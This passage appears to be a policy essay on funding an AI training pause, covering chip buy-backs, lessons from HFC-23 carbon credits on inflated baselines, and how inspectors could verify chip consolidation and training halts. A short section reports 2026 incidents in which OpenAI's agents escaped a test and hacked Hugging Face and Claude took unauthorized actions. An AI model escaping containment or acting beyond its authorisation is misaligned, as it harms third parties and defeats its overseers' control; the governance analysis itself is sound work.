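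These results measure fishermen's profits, but a chip buyer would not be trying to raise profits. *Can vessel buybacks pay off* (Holland, Steiner and Warlick, 2017) also examines which retired catch shares were worth having. When catch shares began in 2011, boats were catching less than half of their limit for most species. For all but four stocks, the retired boats' share was never needed. A funder should likewise find out what is limiting training before it buys anything. If developers are short of electricity or fast connections between chips, removing some chips may change very little.

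The AI equivalent of the Bering Sea cooperative would be a fixed compute allowance for each remaining developer. A developer that could not use more chips for training would have less reason to buy them. But if governments can enforce such allowances, they may not need the buy-back, except to get developers to agree.

A buy-back can also fail if other countries don't take part. Squires and colleagues describe an Italian programme that bought out swordfish boats in the Mediterranean, after which boats from other countries caught more. A programme for tuna boats in the Pacific did better, partly because Japan was the main market for the highest grade of tuna and could refuse fish from boats outside the programme. The few countries that supply chip-making equipment have similar power over anyone who wants to build a chip factory.

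### How much a purchase removes

A funder who buys chips also raises their price, and chip makers respond by producing more. Suppose that for each $1 increase in price, makers supply *s* more chips and private buyers take *d* fewer. If the funder takes *Q* chips, they must come from one of those two sources, so a price rise of Δ*p* has to satisfy

*Q* = *s* × Δ*p* + *d* × Δ*p*

The price therefore rises by *Q* ÷ (*s* + *d*), and private use falls by

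*Q* × *d* ÷ (*s* + *d*)

If *s* is 2 and *d* is 1, only a third of the purchase reduces the number of chips available to others. The other two-thirds are chips that nobody would have made without the purchase. If something caps production, *s* is zero and the whole purchase reduces the number available to others.

Suppose a chip costs $30,000. For each $1,000 the price rises, makers produce 200,000 more chips a year and private buyers buy 100,000 fewer. The funder wants 3 million chips.

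| | Makers can expand | Production capped |
|---|---|---|
| New price | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Funder's bill | $120 billion | $180 billion |
| Extra chips made | 2 million | None |
| Fall in private use | 1 million | 3 million |
| Cost per chip removed from private use | $120,000 | $60,000 |

The cap raises the total bill because the funder has to outbid private buyers for every chip, but it halves the cost of each chip removed. To reduce private use by only 1 million chips, the funder would pay $40 billion with the cap and $120 billion without it.

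A buy-back would probably increase chip production only slightly at first. New chip factories take years to build, so makers that already sell everything they can produce cannot expand much within six months. A quick purchase would therefore remove more chips than a slow one. If the funder kept buying for several years, makers would build factories to supply it, and those factories would remain after the funding ended.

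If a buy-back raised chip prices by a third, Anthropic would hardly stop buying, because serving customers is so profitable for it. Universities, start-ups and companies with less profitable uses would be more likely to drop out. Even if the total number of chips in use fell by the full number bought back, frontier training might fall very little, unless the funder bought directly from frontier developers and stopped them from replacing the chips.

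### Buying the factory instead of the chips

The economist Bård Harstad considered this problem for fossil fuels in *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* (2012). Suppose some countries want to reduce emissions and others do not. If the first group burns less coal, the price falls and the others burn more. If it mines less, the price rises and the others mine more. In the paper, the first group buys foreign coal deposits and leaves them in the ground.

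The first group buys the deposits that are most expensive to mine. These are cheap because they would have earned their owners little, and they are the ones that owners would have started mining if the price had risen. After the purchase, a somewhat higher price no longer leads to more coal being mined. In the formula, *s* becomes zero over that range of prices. The first group can then cut its own mining without anyone else replacing it.

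The chip equivalent is production makers would add if the price rose, such as planned factories and older lines that are expensive to run. A line that costs $31,000 per chip to run makes no profit when chips sell for $30,000, so its owner might sell the right to use it for very little. If the funder has already pushed the price to $60,000 by buying chips, the owner will want up to $29,000 for each chip it agrees not to make. The funder should therefore buy the spare capacity before it buys the chips.

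Chip factories differ from coal deposits because people can build more of them, and some existing ones can switch from phone chips to AI chips. Buying one maker's spare production lines would therefore help only until another maker expanded. The funder would have more control further up the supply chain, where ASML alone makes the lithography machines that advanced factories need. A contract limiting how many of these machines ASML sells would hold back every advanced factory at once, though it would also affect the production of phones and computers.

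As a compromise, the funder could buy chip orders, taking over a place in the maker's queue and asking it not to produce the chips. The maker would save on materials, so it should accept less than the full price. But it could also sell the same production slot to somebody else. To prevent this, the contract would have to cap the maker's total output of AI chips, so the funder would be paying for a production cap.

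Harstad's argument also applies to a pause without any chip purchase. When developers stop training and rent out their chips, rental prices fall and developers outside the agreement can afford to train more. He reports that most estimates of this effect in climate policy, where it is called leakage, are between 5 and 25 percent, with higher estimates when the group taking part is small. Nobody seems to have made a similar estimate for AI.

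### Destroying, storing or reusing the chips

Destroying the chips is the surest way to keep them out of training and the easiest to prove to other governments. But it wastes hardware that could earn about $14 billion a year in rent per million H100-equivalents, and the buyer could not get the chips back if it later decided the purchase was a mistake.

Storage keeps that option open. Squires and colleagues note that governments that kept boats had to maintain them, and lost money as some sank and the rest fell in value. Chips become outdated quickly, so a stored chip would lose most of its value in a few years. A government with 5 million idle chips might also be tempted to train its own model, and other countries would have good reason to worry about that.

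*The Stockpile Solution*, a blog post, proposes that governments buy fossil fuels and store them forever. It calls this the heart of Harstad's argument, but a government that stockpiles coal leaves the mines open, and the higher price encourages them to produce more. Harstad's buyer acquires the deposits themselves to prevent that. Stockpiling AI chips has the same weakness as stockpiling coal, because it leaves the chip factories open and encourages them to produce more.

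The buyer could recover some of the money by renting the chips out for serving existing models, with a ban on training. But if the customers would otherwise have rented from a cloud company, that company now has idle chips, which it can rent to someone who wants to train. The purchase would then have moved the training to other machines. Reuse does less damage when the users could not have paid for chips at all, such as safety researchers without a budget. Fishing buy-backs had a similar problem when they let owners take their boats to another overfished area.

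A funder that wants a short delay and expects to change its mind should store the chips, even though they will lose value. Destroying them is better for a permanent reduction.

### A premium for undeclared chips

Some owners would keep their chips hidden, and Krueger suggested paying a large mark-up to get them back. A hidden chip becomes more valuable as legal ones become scarce. Suppose a funder pays $15,000 for a declared chip, while someone with a hidden one could earn $60,000 by using it. If that person faced no risk of punishment, they would ask for $60,000, four times the ordinary price.

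But a standing offer of $60,000 would encourage owners of declared chips to lose them. It would also pay smugglers to bring in more.

Penalties can replace much of the mark-up. Suppose a holder who keeps a chip has a one-in-four chance of being caught, losing the chip and paying a $100,000 fine. Keeping it is then worth only $20,000 on average, which is three-quarters of the chip's $60,000 value minus a quarter of the fine. The funder could offer slightly more than $20,000, making it much less profitable to hide a declared chip. This works only if inspectors have a real chance of finding the chip.

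The offer should also be brief and cover only chips that were already missing by a cut-off date. Makers' sales records and serial numbers could show which chips left the factory before that date, and the funder could refuse any chip that its last recorded owner had declared. The funder should announce the offer and the cut-off date together, because an owner who hears about the premium in advance has time to hide some chips.

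## HFC-23 credits and payment for training that never happens

A funder can count the chips it buys, but when it pays for a pause it has to estimate how much training would have happened without the payment. This estimate is called the baseline. Additionality is the part of the reduction that would not have happened without the payment. If a developer would have trained on 10,000 chips and is paid to train on none, all 10,000 are additional, but none are if it had already decided to stop.

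Only the developer knows its training plans, and it gains by overstating them. Carbon markets have the same problem. A well-documented case involves factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 and, in the process, a little HFC-23, a waste gas that warms the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the UN's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) let factories in developing countries earn credits for destroying this gas and sell them to polluters in richer countries. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide.

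### A waste gas worth more than the product

The Kyoto rules counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A typical factory made about 30 kilograms of it with each tonne of refrigerant, a waste rate of 3 percent. For each tonne of refrigerant, it could therefore earn

0.03 × 11,700 = 351 credits

At $10 each, those credits brought in $3,510. The refrigerant sold for $1,500 to $2,000 a tonne, according to the German research institute Oeko-Institut, and destroying the waste gas cost at most $281. At those prices, a factory could have thrown the refrigerant away and still made a profit. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reports that credit prices later rose above €24.

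The UN saw that factories might produce extra HFC-23 to earn credits, so it set two limits. It credited refrigerant output only up to the factory's best year between 2000 and 2004. It credited waste only up to 3 percent of output or the factory's lowest annual rate in those years, whichever was lower. A factory earned no extra credits above these limits, but it still lost money if it stayed below them. A factory that cut its waste rate from 3 to 2 percent would have lost 117 credits per tonne of refrigerant.

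### What factories did when the credits stopped

Some factories reached their output limit before the year ended, so for a while extra waste gas earned them nothing. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that factories made significantly less HFC-23 during these periods than when they could claim credits for it.

Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a request to change the rules, gives details from 163 monitoring reports on 19 projects. Two factories went through whole monitoring periods without credits, and both cut their waste rates well below the limit, one of them to 1.1 percent. Another factory made 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its output limit, then cut or stopped production and started again on the first day of the next crediting year. Eleven factories kept their waste rates at or just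 above the waste-rate limit, although most factories' rates had varied much more before the scheme.

Two factories are a small sample, and a UN panel found that the allegations were correct for particular factories but that others behaved differently (CDM Executive Board, *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)*). The panel also found that 14 of the 19 factories had their highest output in the last year that counted towards their limits. The scheme had become public in 2003 (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016, *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*), so factories had time to raise their output before the baseline period ended in 2004. But demand for refrigerant was growing anyway, and the panel called the output pattern inconclusive.

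Munnings and his colleagues think the errors may have cancelled out. The limits stayed fixed while demand grew, so factories may also have destroyed gas without earning credits. In their middle scenario, 12 factories received credits for 5,926 tonnes of HFC-23 that they would never have emitted, and destroyed 5,941 tonnes without credit. That scenario depends on a growth rate suggested by one expert. With other assumptions about growth and incentives, the result under the actual rules ranges from 147 million credits too many to 503 million too few. Even with years of monitoring data on a fairly simple chemical process, researchers could not establish what the factories would have done without the scheme.

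The evidence from Russia is stronger, because the rules changed while the factories were running. Two Russian sites earned credits under Joint Implementation, a sister scheme to the CDM, for destroying HFC-23 and another waste gas, sulphur hexafluoride. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) reports that in June 2011 two projects dropped the CDM's limits, backdated to January 2010, and that their waste gas rose abruptly to unprecedented levels. A third project never had limits, and its waste rose when crediting began. At one plant, the waste rate for sulphur hexafluoride rose from 2 percent to 16.9 percent, according to *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015).

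Schneider and Kollmuss estimate that the Russian plants received 28 to 33 million credits too many, or 66 to 79 percent of those issued without the limits. Project documents and audits did not prevent this. According to the original documents, the sites had already destroyed some HFC-23 before the scheme; according to the revised ones, they had not. A different auditor confirmed each version. Russia was responsible for approving its own projects, and its Kyoto target was so easy to meet that it had little reason to object to excess credits. A government that certified its own AI companies' baselines while foreign funders paid would also have little reason to challenge them.

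### Tighter rules and what followed

After the complaints, the UN lowered the creditable waste rate to 1 percent for every factory. The revision proposed in 2011 also based the output limit on a factory's average past production instead of its best year, according to CDM Watch (2011). But factories kept the old rules until their existing crediting periods ended, which campaigners complained about in a statement on PR Newswire. From December 2012, New Zealand barred companies in its carbon market from using HFC-23 credits, and the European Union did the same after April 2013.

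Paying for the incinerators directly would have cost far less. Munnings and his colleagues put the price of an incinerator at about $13.6 million, or roughly $260 million for 19 factories. The CDM gave those factories over 540 million credits, worth $5.4 billion at $10 each. A funder can't easily cover the cost of a pause directly, because much of that cost is the developer's lost business, which doesn't appear on an invoice.

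The bans also left factories with less reason to keep burning the gas. Munnings and his colleagues cite an estimate that the factories would emit the equivalent of 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if they left the scheme. Global HFC-23 emissions peaked in 2018–19 and had fallen about 16 percent by 2023, to 14,200 tonnes, according to UNEP, the UN's environment programme. Most of that gas is missing from official reports. UNEP (2026) estimates that emissions inferred from the atmosphere exceed reported emissions by 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes.

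### Plans as a bargaining tool

The cheapest way for a developer to inflate its baseline is to announce a bigger training run. Suppose it would have trained on 40,000 chips, says it will use 80,000, and accepts a limit of 20,000. The funder pays for a cut of 60,000 chips and gets a cut of 20,000. If *b* is the true plan, *B* the announced plan and *L* the limit in the contract, the additional share is

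(*b* − *L*) ÷ (*B* − *L*)

In this example, one-third of the chips the funder pays for would otherwise have been used for training, so it pays three times as much as it thinks for each chip taken out of training. A developer loses little by announcing ambitious training plans, and the announcement may even please its investors.

If the funder asked for proof of planned training, such as signed contracts for chips and electricity, a developer could order chips early to supply it. Once it had the chips, it would train on them unless paid not to, so an honest audit would confirm the inflated baseline. The refrigerant factories didn't need to lie either, because they really made the gas they destroyed.

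Public calls for restraint are also poor evidence of a developer's plans. According to Axios, the New York legislator Alex Bores wrote that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. A developer could ask for a slower race in public and still show a funder private plans to move very fast.

### The unpaid pauses of 2026

Both leading developers held back some work in 2026 without being paid to. In July, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, Axios reported. In August, OpenAI said it was pausing some model work over safety concerns. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if its safeguards were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

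About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also temporarily paused some training and cybersecurity tests, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April, according to Fortune (2026). A funder that had agreed in June to pay for each week without such training would have paid for pauses that would have happened anyway. The funder could not have predicted them from Anthropic's public position, although that position covered only the most capable models.

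These pauses were partial. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* (2026) notes that the companies went on training and deploying new models. The pauses are therefore good evidence that a developer might stop some work for a few weeks, but weak evidence that it would stop everything for six months without being paid.

A funder that buys a short halt risks wasting most of its money. Suppose a developer would have stopped training for six weeks even without payment. If the funder buys a 26-week halt starting on the same day, about 23 percent of the halt would have happened anyway. If it buys an eight-week halt, 75 percent would have. Funders concerned about additionality should therefore buy only long, broad pauses.

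Developers also have private reasons to pause. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would leave without a pause. To avoid paying for a pause that would happen anyway, the funder could pay only for time beyond what a developer's own safety policy requires. But the developer could weaken its policy before signing, so the funder would have to use the version in force on an earlier date. Anthropic loosened its policy in February 2026 even though no payment was expected.

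A payment may still be useful when the developer would have paused anyway, because a contract fixes the end date of a pause that the company could otherwise end whenever it liked. Rivals can then plan around that date. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing". This predictability is worth some money, though much less than the price of a whole pause.

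### Four ways to limit overpayment

The funder could fix the baseline on a past date, apply a common benchmark to every developer, pay per unit of verified capacity, or exclude new entrants. The example below compares these options using invented figures, in thousands of chips.

| Developer | Chips owned | Would train on | Says it would train on | Trained on last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding | 50 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
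| Slowing | 40 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| New | 10 | 5 | 30 | 0 |

Suppose stopping costs a developer $10,000 for each chip it would have trained on. The funder offers $10,000 for each chip in the baseline, and the developer accepts if the total payment covers its cost.

| Baseline | Who accepts | Bill ($ million) | Chips taken out of training | Cost per chip taken out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced plans | All three | 1,500 | 55,000 | $27,000 |
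| Last year's training | Slowing | 300 | 10,000 | $30,000 |
| 40% of verified chips | Slowing | 160 | 10,000 | $16,000 |
| 80% of verified chips | All three | 800 | 55,000 | $15,000 |

If the baseline is set at a date before anyone has heard of the scheme, developers can't raise their payments by announcing new plans or ordering more chips. But a developer whose plans have shrunk since then can still be paid for the old ones. The slowing developer collects $300 million for training it had mostly given up, while the expanding one refuses because the offer covers only half its cost. Burning the gas was so cheap that the refrigerant factories accepted baselines that may have been too low. Munnings and his colleagues warn that sellers with higher costs might drop out, and AI developers have very high costs.

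A common benchmark assumes that every developer would have trained on the same share of its chips, much as the UN assumed a waste rate of 1 percent for HFC-23. No developer can raise the benchmark by changing its own plans or records. But the funder overpays developers who would have trained less than the benchmark, and if the benchmark is low, those who would have trained more turn down the offer. Carbon Market Watch could propose a rate of 0.2 percent for HFC-23 because factories that already had incinerators would have profited even at $1 a credit. With a training benchmark that low, a funder would get almost no pauses.

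If the funder pays for verified capacity, inspectors count chips instead of judging plans. The expanding developer can't charge for 80,000 chips when it owns 50,000. But it can still order more chips before the count, and the funder also pays for chips that would have served customers anyway.

The best choice is probably a fairly high benchmark applied to verified chips that arrived before a past date. The contract would also have to ban training on newer chips, so a developer with large orders on the way would ask for more money. Even in the example, where no developer has chips on order, the funder doesn't know the developers' plans and so pays $800 million for a pause that costs them $550 million.

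Excluding the new developer would save $80 million but leave 5,000 chips training. It would remove one reason to start a company, but an established developer could still expand. The UN addressed the same problem with factories by treating an old factory's output above its historical maximum as if it came from a new one, under the definition in UNFCCC (2005). Excluding new factories also gave owners a reason to keep old ones running, since a replacement would have earned no credits.

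### Companies founded to be bought out

Munnings and his colleagues say that the CDM did not admit new factories, so some critics were wrong to believe that investors built refrigerant factories just to earn credits. Such a rule may be hard to stick to. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Calel 2011) describes a game in which the payer knows that a project exists only for the money and pays anyway.

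Suppose founders could spend $1 billion on a training cluster that would earn them $800 million. They would not normally build it. A funder has announced that it never pays newcomers, but it would value stopping the cluster at $5 billion. Once the cluster is running, the funder is better off paying the founders $1.5 billion to stop than letting them train. The founders expect this, so they build. The funder then pays to stop training that nobody would have started without the scheme.

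Calel finds that repeating the game does not help. The payer could refuse a few times to look tough, but each new project would probably have a different owner, who would still gain most by building. In AI, the cost of getting close to the frontier would deter many imitators, though founders who could resell their chips would risk less than the full $1 billion.

The funder needs a way to refuse payment without the cluster then being used for training. A government could ban companies outside the scheme from training above a set limit, which would leave founders with nothing to sell. A private donor can't do that, so it should expect some newcomers to ask for money.

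## Chip consolidation and the verification of a paid pause

After agreeing on a price with a developer, a funder still has to check that training stops. This is much easier if the chips are in a few known places. The most detailed plan for consolidating them is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. The treaty would bind governments and could last for decades, but a funder could copy much of its procedure into a contract.

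### What the MIRI draft requires

Article V of the draft covers any group of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Each country would have 120 days to find every such cluster on its territory and move it to a site it has declared to an international technical body. By the same deadline, it would have to submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and connections, and it would then have to update the register at least every 90 days.

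A country that wants to move chips must give 14 days' notice and wait for the technical body's approval, even if the chips stay within its borders. Broken and surplus chips count as working ones until inspectors have supervised their destruction.

Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it is and remain privately owned if it accepted monitoring. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a larger site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. For the five leading developers, consolidation would therefore mostly mean letting inspectors in, and a funder would owe them little for moving costs. Universities, start-ups and small cloud companies would do most of the moving.

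The draft also allows governments to pay owners who come forward. They could buy the chips, or let the owners retain ownership and subsidise electricity at the monitored site. They could also buy broken chips cheaply so that nobody repairs them. Scher and colleagues rate such payments as very useful for rounding up clusters of 16 to 100 chips and give them no role for clusters of 10,000 or more. The ratings for satellites follow the opposite pattern, so payment seems to help most where detection is weakest.

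### Which clusters can inspectors find?

The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². The limit of 16 chips depends on how long a small cluster would take to reach those totals. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and twice as many with the less precise 8-bit numbers that developers can also use for training. If 8-bit training uses half of that speed, 16 chips average 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They reach the lower threshold in

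10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

Sixteen chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone with that many unregistered chips could therefore train a small model without the required approval, but would find it impractical to train a banned one.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registering such clusters |
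|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The deadlines come from a timetable in the draft's appendix and conflict with Article V, which gives countries 120 days to register everything. The longer deadline for the smallest clusters is probably more realistic. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy too. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

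A paid pause could work with a less demanding rule if the funder only wants to stop frontier runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposals that would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At the speed assumed above, one chip performs about 1.56 × 10²² operations in six months. Dividing each limit by this figure gives the number of chips in the smallest hidden cluster that could exceed it during a six-month pause.

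| Limit on one run (FLOP) | Smallest cluster inspectors must be able to find (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 64 |
| 10²⁵ | 640 |
| 10²⁶ | 6,400 |
| 10²⁷ | 64,000 |

Inspectors could ignore most of the world's small clusters if the limit on a training run were 10²⁷ FLOP, but at 10²⁴ they would have to find groups of chips that fit in a single room. The funder has to lower the limit as algorithms improve, so a pause becomes harder to verify over several renewals.

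### Counting the chips

A funder has to check that the declared chips exist, that they are where the developer says they are, that they are not training, and that no other chips have taken their place. Each check suits different methods, some of which are more ready for use than others.

To check that the chips exist, inspectors compare sales records with what they see in the building. They don't need to look at every chip. If a share *x* of the chips on the register is missing and inspectors pick *n* at random, their chance of discovering the problem is

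1 − (1 − *x*)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the chips are missing, checking 300 gives a 95 percent chance of noticing, whether the site is supposed to hold 30,000 chips or a million.

Inspectors could start this work now. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate on-site inspection as an established and highly effective way to enforce export controls, though costly and invasive. They rate checking export documents alone as low in effectiveness, because people can forge the documents.

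The main weakness of counting chips is that inspectors may not recognise fake equipment. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China and deceiving inspectors about the missing servers. Modern AI chips have a cryptographic key that can be used to verify their identity, so inspectors should switch on the chips they have picked and run this check instead of trusting a label.

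### Checking where they are

The same key makes it possible to locate a chip from a distance. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 5 milliseconds is at most about 500 kilometres away by cable, because the signal has to travel there and back.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the location-checking software would cost less than $1 million to develop and that a network of servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly for its newer Blackwell chips first. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips. But the method works only once a chip is installed and connected,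 so it misses chips in transit or in a warehouse. A skilled adversary could also interfere with the measurement.

A cruder alternative is to ask the owner to send in specific chips, chosen at random, within a day or two. Avellar and Grunewald, who suggest American embassies as collection points, rate this method as highly effective but untried. It should not disrupt a data centre much, since operators already replace chips that fail.

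Location is the easiest of the four checks for American frontier developers because their sites are too large to hide. The location check matters more for small clusters and chips abroad.

### Telling training from ordinary use

A chip may be in the right building and still be used for training. Under the assumptions above, a developer with a million H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 12 days, so a banned run could begin and end between monthly visits. The funder therefore needs continuous monitoring at the largest sites. The US nuclear regulator provides a precedent, as it keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial plant.

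Power use shows whether a data centre is busy, but not what it is doing. Traffic between chips is a better indicator, because training with the algorithms of 2025 required much faster connections between chips than serving customers did. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest limiting those connections. But the distinction is becoming less clear, because much of the computation in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, consists of the model producing answers, as it does for customers.

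Inspectors could also ask the developer to declare what it has run on its chips, then rerun a sample of that work on machines they trust and compare the results. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that developers give inspectors the code for training on monitored clusters. It notes that methods for proving which data went into a model still need research before anyone can use them.

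Verification would need fewer people on site if chips could report or restrict their own use. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that versions secure against a capable government were two to five years away, although weaker ones might take only months. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* acknowledges that some of this hardware is not ready to deploy. A pause that began now would therefore depend on inspectors, cameras and meters inside the data centre. The main limit is confidentiality, because inspectors who can see enough to recognise training can also see trade secrets and customers' data.

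If inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, the MIRI draft requires the owner to turn them off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this part of verification solvable because an operator can cut the power to a whole site. A shutdown costs a developer far more than a halt to training, so the contract should specify who pays if an honest developer has to shut down because the inspectors' instruments give inconclusive results.

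### Looking for chips nobody declared

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, once concentrated on facilities that governments had declared. Avellar and Grunewald say this contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s. A funder that monitors only declared chips could similarly miss undeclared ones.

Sales records and satellite images are the main tools for finding undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, because the cooling equipment is unusual for a building of that size. The cooling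 equipment of a 1,000-chip data centre looks much like a hospital's or a hotel's.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be difficult. That range includes the 64,000 chips needed to break a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in six months. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

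A company is more likely to replace paused chips by renting than by building a secret data centre. Renting 64,000 H100-equivalents for six months at $1.60 an hour would cost about $450 million, or 5 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. An auditor with full access to the company's accounts should be able to trace a payment of that size. The funder could also ask cloud providers to have auditors check how much capacity they supply to each customer, a method Avellar and Grunewald rate as new and moderately effective. Neither method would help much against a government that controls both the developer and the cloud provider.

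Phones and laptops are a smaller worry because training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, according to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the plan.

A secret training project also needs skilled people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical. Inspectors could interview a large share of that group. The draft would also void secrecy agreements that stop employees from reporting violations, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Interviews are possible today, but people may stay silent if their own government might punish them. A small project also has few people who could talk.

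The draft lets a country request an inspection at 24 hours' notice if a tip looks credible. The draft's governing council must agree unanimously, and at first its only members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. A funder could get a stronger right by paying a company only after it consents to surprise visits.

### How the United States bought Russian weapons uranium

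The United States has paid a distrusted rival to give up dangerous material. After the Soviet Union broke up, American officials feared that thieves might steal uranium from retired Russian warheads, or that Russia might put it into new ones. Thomas Neff proposed in 1991 that the United States buy it, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Last HEU-LEU program shipment to leave Russia* (2013).

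In February 1993, Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, over 20 years, as Pavlov and Rybachenkov recount in *Looking Back*. American power plants would use the diluted uranium as fuel. World Nuclear News' *Russia completes Megatons to Megawatts work* describes the 1994 contract under which two companies, the US Enrichment Corporation (later USEC) and Russia's Techsnabexport, handled the trade.

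Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Shipment Completes Megatons to Megawatts Program* (2013) puts the cost at $8 billion for more than 14,000 tonnes of fuel. That is about $400,000 for each warhead's worth of uranium, although the United States also gave Russia natural uranium in return. USEC could sell the fuel to power companies, which used it to produce nearly a tenth of American electricity.

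American monitors made 24 visits a year to four Russian sites to check that the fuel came from weapons uranium, according to Oak Ridge Today's *Deliveries are 95 percent complete*. They measured the enrichment of uranium in containers, and instruments on the pipes at the blending plants recorded how much highly enriched uranium went in and how dilute the mixture was coming out. Russian monitors could check that American plants used the fuel only for peaceful purposes. Thomas (2013), in *Update on HEU Downblending in Russia*, notes that this monitoring was to continue until the last of the Russian fuel had left the sites covered.

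The United States could be fairly sure of what it had bought, but the deal still required some trust. The monitors did not watch Russia dismantle its warheads, so they could confirm that the uranium was weapons-grade but not that a particular warhead was gone. The deal also did not require Russia to declare how much weapons uranium it was keeping, so the United States was much less sure of what remained.

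Monitoring did not prevent disputes over money either. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* reports that five deliveries were late, partly because Russia was unhappy with its revenue. By the end of 1999, USEC had received about 19 tonnes less than the agreement called for. A developer could put similar pressure on a funder mid-pause by threatening to resume training.

### Would it work with Chinese developers?

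The uranium deal makes it a little easier to imagine an American government paying Chinese developers. It lasted 20 years, under three American presidents, and both countries gained from it. But Russia was selling material it no longer needed and had stopped producing for weapons. Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, and Chinese factories are trying to make more. The developers would want a high price for chips they are still using, and the deal would also have to limit new production.

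Many of the chips may also be in China illegally. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought in between 100,000 and a million H100s. For comparison, Epoch AI attributes about 1.12 million chips to owners in China. A seller could hardly declare smuggled chips without a promise of immunity from prosecution for itself and its suppliers. An American amnesty would reward people who broke export controls, so Congress might refuse it.

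Records for newer chips should be better. Astral Codex Ten reports that since January 2026, American rules have required chipmakers to vet their customers and certify how securely those customers' clients store the chips. The rules came with a decision to allow sales of certain chips to China, and they would give a funder a partial list of Chinese chips to start from.

China would probably insist on inspecting American sites in return, as Russia did. The MIRI draft would already require approval from both countries' inspectors for any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. American developers would then have to admit Chinese inspectors to their data centres, and might ask the funder for more money because of the risk to their secrets.

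The funder could avoid some of these problems by buying something it can measure on delivery, as USEC did. It might rent a Chinese developer's chips and keep them busy with its own work, such as calculations for medical research. If the results came back correct and on time, the chips must have spent most of that time on the funder's work. This would need far fewer inspectors inside Chinese data centres, but it would not reveal any undeclared chips.

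A funder could also pay developers to release models later instead of training less. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a LessWrong post, points out that anyone can see when a company releases a model. It also argues that Chinese companies, which are some months behind, would lose little from a short delay that applied to everyone. That may be true, but a developer can keep training while it delays a release, so the funder would be buying more time to test models before the public gets them rather than a pause.

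Alongside the uranium deal, the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet nuclear researchers employed on peaceful projects so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. A funder might likewise pay researchers idled by a pause, wherever they live, to work on safety, because they could otherwise join a developer that has not signed the pause agreement.

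### How large must the penalty be?

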